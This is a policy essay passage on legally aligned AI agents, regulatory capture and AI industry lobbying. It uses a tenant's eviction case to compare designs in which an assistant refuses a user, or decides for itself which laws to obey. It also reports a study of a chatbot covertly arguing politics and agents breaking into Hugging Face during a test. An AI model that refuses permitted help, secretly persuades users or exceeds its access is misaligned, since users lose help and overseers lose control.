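Defenders of legal alignment have several ways to limit the damage from bad laws. One, described by Kolt and colleagues, is to treat law as a *lower bound*, a minimum to which other ethical constraints can be added. This answers the complaint that law permits too much. For example, a company may lawfully sell a worthless product to a confused old man, but an AI agent with additional ethical constraints could decline to help. A lower bound doesn't solve the problem of laws that forbid too much. If a rule forbids a tenant to shelter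 her sister, adding constraints won't let the agent help them.

A narrower duty to obey the law might exclude many laws that serve the powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues' main proposal covers "core parts of constitutional and criminal law", and they think a duty to obey literally every law could be too burdensome. That core would mostly exclude import quotas and licensing rules, the kind of law that Stigler thought industries buy. But criminal law has also served the powerful, and the Black Act was a criminal statute. The injustice in America's crack laws, however, lay mainly in the punishment, so an agent could refuse to sell crack without doing anyone an injustice, but might do one by helping prosecutors apply the hundred-to-one ratio.

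Kolt and colleagues argue that letting an AI agent obey only the laws that deserve obedience would make the law less certain, undermine its equal application and in time erode the rule of law. One could add that the agent would learn from its training which laws deserve obedience, so its developer would gain something like a private veto over legislation. This is a strong argument against a general power to choose which laws to obey, but a weaker one against a few exceptions that the developer publishes in advance, since human professionals have always had some right to refuse on grounds of conscience.

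The critics have the most reason to welcome law-following agents in government. In Weingast's theory, officials will obey an unlawful order if each expects the others to. A law-following agent would refuse regardless of what the others did. In the immigration cases, an agent that checked every deportation against existing court orders might have prevented many of the violations that Lawfare counted.

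But someone in government would have to want such an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether American law could require one, since the president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the agent had to accept the president's interpretation, it would be a much weaker check. The agent also would not help against a government like Hungary's, which changed the law before using it.

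The last proposal is that an agent follow international human rights law where national law violates human rights. This matters most outside democracies, where the argument from elected legislatures never applied. Even without this proposal, legal alignment requires choosing which country's law an agent should follow, and Kolt and colleagues list the location of the user, the servers and the developer among the possible bases for that choice. An agent that always followed the user's local law would help censors act against journalists in countries where the law permits censorship.

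Human rights treaties at least have the formal consent of most governments, although TWAIL scholars doubt how freely governments gave it. A bigger practical difficulty is that the rights are broad and often conflict. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects property and an adequate standard of living, including housing, so a landlord and a tenant could each cite it. Anthropic based some principles in Claude's original 2023 constitution on the Declaration, but Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version does not incorporate such texts.

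### An eviction rule under four designs

Suppose a landlords' association persuades a state legislature to require tenants to report any guest who stays more than 14 nights. If a tenant fails to, the landlord may end her lease on three days' notice, and the court may not consider her reasons. Mara's sister has left a violent partner and has been sleeping on Mara's sofa for three weeks. Mara asks the AI assistant that handles her letters to the landlord not to mention the stay. The landlord has his own AI agent, which reads the building's entry records.

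| Design | Mara's assistant | The landlord's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict obedience | Refuses to write to the landlord unless it can report the sister | Sends the notice as soon as the rule allows |
| Obedience with disclosure to the user | Refuses, but explains why, and tells her about exceptions and legal aid | Sends the notice if he still wants to, after explaining the exceptions to him |
| Core law only | Leaves the sister out | Sends the notice, and may ignore other housing rules too |
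| Human rights override | Probably leaves the sister out | Might refuse to send the notice |

The rule gives Mara a duty and the landlord a power. If both agents strictly obey the law, her assistant must stop her from breaking the rule, while his agent is free to help him use it. Suppose he has 2,000 flats and 200 such guests a year, and his human manager used to spot one in twenty. An agent that spots them all could raise the number of notices from 10 to 200. However, the agent would also refuse to change Mara's locks early or keep her deposit, both of which some landlords do now.

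Disclosure leaves the rule in force but gives Mara information she can use. The statute may contain an exception for people escaping violence, which few tenants would know about. If it does not, she can report the stay and ask the landlord to allow it, get a lawyer or write the letter herself. The assistant can also tell her that landlords lobbied for the rule, which she and her neighbours might consider at the next election. Pattison and colleagues' scoring would still count this response as a refusal, but it is far more useful to her than a flat no.

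If AI agents had to obey only core law, a landlord's agent could ignore many of the rules that protect tenants. Rules on notice periods, repairs and deposits are not core law, at least where breaking them is not a crime. The landlord has thousands of chances to profit from ignoring them, while Mara has one. A narrow duty to obey therefore removes tenants' protections along with their burdens, and a tenant who needed the protections more than she minded the burdens would be worse off. A legislature could avoid this by adding tenant protection to the core, but then landlords would have a reason to lobby about what belongs in it.

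The case for overriding the statute depends heavily on where Mara lives. The UN committee that oversees the main treaty on social and economic rights holds that people facing eviction should have proper notice and a legal remedy. A rule that stops a court from hearing a tenant's reasons is hard to reconcile with that. But the United States signed the treaty in 1977 and has never ratified it. An American agent that followed it would be using a treaty the Senate never approved to overrule a statute that elected legislators passed, however much the landlords had helped them. The landlord would also cite his right to property, and agents from two companies might well reach opposite conclusions about the same flat.

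For ordinary private disputes, obedience with disclosure seems the best of the four. The assistant does not have to decide which statutes count, and Mara remains free to disobey at her own risk, which may eventually bring the rule to the attention of a court or a newspaper. An override makes more sense for the journalist, whose government holds no elections that could change the law. Disclosure requires the assistant to be candid about who wanted a law, even when the company that made the assistant lobbied for it.

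## Can AI companies write the law their own systems follow?

Suppose the company that made Mara's assistant also sells software that reads entry records, and so joined the landlords in lobbying for the 14-night rule. When she complains that the assistant won't help her, the company answers that it is accountable to the public because the assistant obeys a statute her elected legislature passed. The assistant does obey the statute, but the company helped to write the rule it now cites as proof of that accountability.

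Long before AI, firms could write the rules they had to follow. The press manufacturer whose draft an agency adopted can also boast that it complies with the regulation. But an AI company has more ways to influence the rule. It can lobby over the wording, it trains the model that interprets the rule for millions of people, and legislators may use the same model to draft the next version.

The problem is smaller for ordinary criminal law, because AI companies have much less influence over it than over statutes about AI. Kolt and colleagues note that new AI statutes in California and New York refer to conduct by models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. AI companies had no part in defining those crimes, so a model that refuses to steal is not following a rule its maker wrote.

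### How employers came to define compliance

A company can also shape a law without lobbying anyone. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term *legal endogeneity* for the process by which organisations subject to a law come to shape what people take it to require. Her main example was American employment discrimination law:

1. In 1964 Congress banned discrimination by employers, but it did not define discrimination or say what an employer must do to comply.
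2. Employers wanted to show that they were complying, so they wrote policies and set up grievance procedures and formal evaluations. They could choose structures that left managers in control.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another, until having them seemed to be what the law required.
4. Employers' lawyers pointed to the structures in court. Judges began by mentioning them, later treated them as relevant, and finally inferred from them that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether they worked.

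*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, tested the last step on 1,024 federal decisions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time, especially when the plaintiff had little clout. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* adds that employers were much more likely to win when judges accepted the structures uncritically.

Employers with good procedures may also win because they discriminate less. But a judge can't know this without checking how well the procedures work, because some work much better than others. Using data on 708 workplaces, Alexandra Kalev and colleagues found in 2006 that making somebody responsible for diversity increased the number of women and black people in management much more than diversity training did. Courts do sometimes check. In 1998 the Supreme Court held the city of Boca Raton liable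 for the harassment of a lifeguard, partly because it had never distributed its harassment policy to staff at the beach.

American AI law has begun in a similar way. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The statute lists subjects the framework must cover but leaves much of the content to the developer. Legislators had a decent reason for this design, since nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules. But if a court later has to decide what a careful developer does, the companies' frameworks will be obvious evidence.

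The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 between AI companies and President Trump may follow the same course. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The standards may be strict, but their drafters will have to decide whether to accept teams and auditors the companies have already chosen.

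### Lobbying and election money

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. The interviewer had shown them a list of channels of influence, and the counts show which ones they noticed, not which ones worked. Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak, whereas Stigler had expected industries to want rules that kept out competitors. Most also thought the industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

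Lobbying by the newer companies has grown quickly since then. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives figures from the Financial Times for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026:

| Company | Spending | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Roughly unchanged |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Roughly unchanged |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
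| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These sums are still small compared with the roughly $4 billion that all clients spend on federal lobbying in a year.

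The companies and their owners put far more into elections. Most of this money went through super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

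The donors fund two rival networks, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety bill, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

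In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the writer Molly White (2026) found that the side supported by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive November races with results by the next morning. White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* how the cryptocurrency PACs inflate their success rates by backing candidates in safe seats. She thinks much of the PACs' influence in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. If so, defeats reduce that influence, because legislators have less reason to fear that a PAC will finance their opponents when the last few opponents it financed lost.

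### What the industry failed to get

Many AI companies have wanted a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called *pre-emption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported another attempt that November, which also failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

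In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte offered a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the proposal would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

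By December Congress had three major proposals before it, including a revised one from Trahan. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and a company that wants no federal regulation can tolerate ambitious bills as long as they don't become law.

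Voters and state officials have also acted against the industry. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Two weeks later California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

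Disagreement among the companies made some of these defeats more likely. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed federal or European agreements as complying with state rules. Public First's spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But like Yandle's bootleggers, a company that supports stricter rules may gain from them because its rivals find them harder to meet, even if it also sincerely thinks the rules are necessary.

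### Is this capture?

The evidence on New York's RAISE Act comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which has tests of public interest, intention and cause. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities in June 2025. That version banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

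The text clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, and the industry's intention is just as clear, since Leading the Future had announced in November that Bores would be its first target. The version both houses passed is a reasonable guide to what elected legislators thought the public needed. It is harder to establish why the text changed. Hochul may have wanted New York's rules to match California's, or she may have feared a federal lawsuit, since Trump had issued his order the week before. She also kept some terms stricter than California's, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, where California generally allows 15 days. The evidence shows strong influence, and perhaps weak capture, since the law is probably still better than no law.

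The case for capture is weaker in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to begin in August 2026. In July 2025 more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause, and they got most of it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, so officials might have postponed the duties even without lobbying. Companies may have had some influence over that delay too, because their staff sit on the committees that write the standards. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. Proving capture would require evidence that the original dates would have survived without the lobbying.

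Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are less cautious. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they regard the large AI companies' control over regulation as a serious threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists some of their evidence, including former policymakers who now work for AI companies, large political donations, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. This evidence is good reason for suspicion, but it shows opportunities for influence more than the effects of influence on a particular rule.

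### AI as a lobbyist

AI also makes some kinds of influence cheaper. Suppose an expert comment on a draft regulation costs $20,000 in lawyers' time, and AI cuts this to $1,000. A landlords' association with $400,000 could then submit 400 comments instead of 20, and a tenants' group with $10,000 could submit ten instead of none. The association could still submit forty times as many, but its 400th comment would probably repeat an earlier one, while the tenants' first might raise a new point. AI lowers the cost of expertise, which seemed to be the main reason for wealthy organisations' success in Carpenter's study of financial regulation, but it doesn't lower the cost of hiring a senator's former aide.

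Legislators already answer emails written by AI models. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators replied to 17.3% of the emails written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, which writes much less well than today's models.

Fake public support is an older problem. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake, and that broadband companies had paid for millions of them. Officials can often spot such campaigns because the comments are nearly identical. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments, which he submitted to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. People he tested could not tell them from human ones.

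In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicates before analysing 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. That method would miss a campaign in which an AI model worded each comment differently. Tran and colleagues cite research showing that mass comments have little measurable effect on final rules, so the greater danger may be that officials stop trusting comments from ordinary people.

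Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't gain control of the information regulators use through comments alone. Their main result eases concern about one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Companies can also influence the information regulators use by paying for research or talking to officials directly.

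AI can also persuade voters. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A company might therefore be tempted to have its chatbot quietly favour the laws it wants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something similar on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Over eight weeks, a chatbot that covertly argued about an economic policy whenever the subject came up moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Secret persuasion thus seems a poor method, but a one-point shift among tens of millions of users could still decide a close vote.

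### Proposed safeguards

One proposal would require companies to disclose more about their lobbying. Federal reports name the bills a company lobbied on but need not state which side it took. Iowa makes lobbyists declare whether they are for or against a bill. If more places had such a rule, Mara's assistant could tell her that its maker had supported the 14-night limit. Campaign Legal Center also wants stronger disclosure rules for election spending and, ultimately, an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2010.

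Companies can also publish the instructions they give their models. Kolt and colleagues complain that decisions about their content are often opaque and get too little public scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their main documents, so outsiders can check whether the text favours the company's own reading of a disputed law. But a model may not follow these instructions as intended. An auditor could ask the model about fifty laws its developer had lobbied for and fifty similar laws the developer had not lobbied for, and see whether it mentioned objections to both groups equally often.

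Such audits would be of little use if the auditor depended on the company. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has the same incentive to favor the company as an arbitrator has to favor an employer who might choose him again. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. The SAFE AI Act, now before Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. The companies would not choose these evaluators, but the evaluators might come to see the risks as company staff do, or hope to work for the companies later.

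*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to regulate AI will also rely on the dominant companies for technical advice, which invites capture. This risk is a reason to legislate carefully, but waiting leaves the companies to set their own rules. Wei and colleagues recommend developing technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research independently of the industry.

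Finally, people could keep control of lawmaking. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was harmless, and legislators had copied bills from lobbyists for years. A legislature's staff using a company's model to draft the law on that company's liability would be more worrying. A legislature could require members to disclose when a model has drafted a bill, to compare drafts from competing companies' models when the bill concerns AI, and to name a member who will explain every clause. These rules would not stop members from voting for text they had not read, which already happened before language models.
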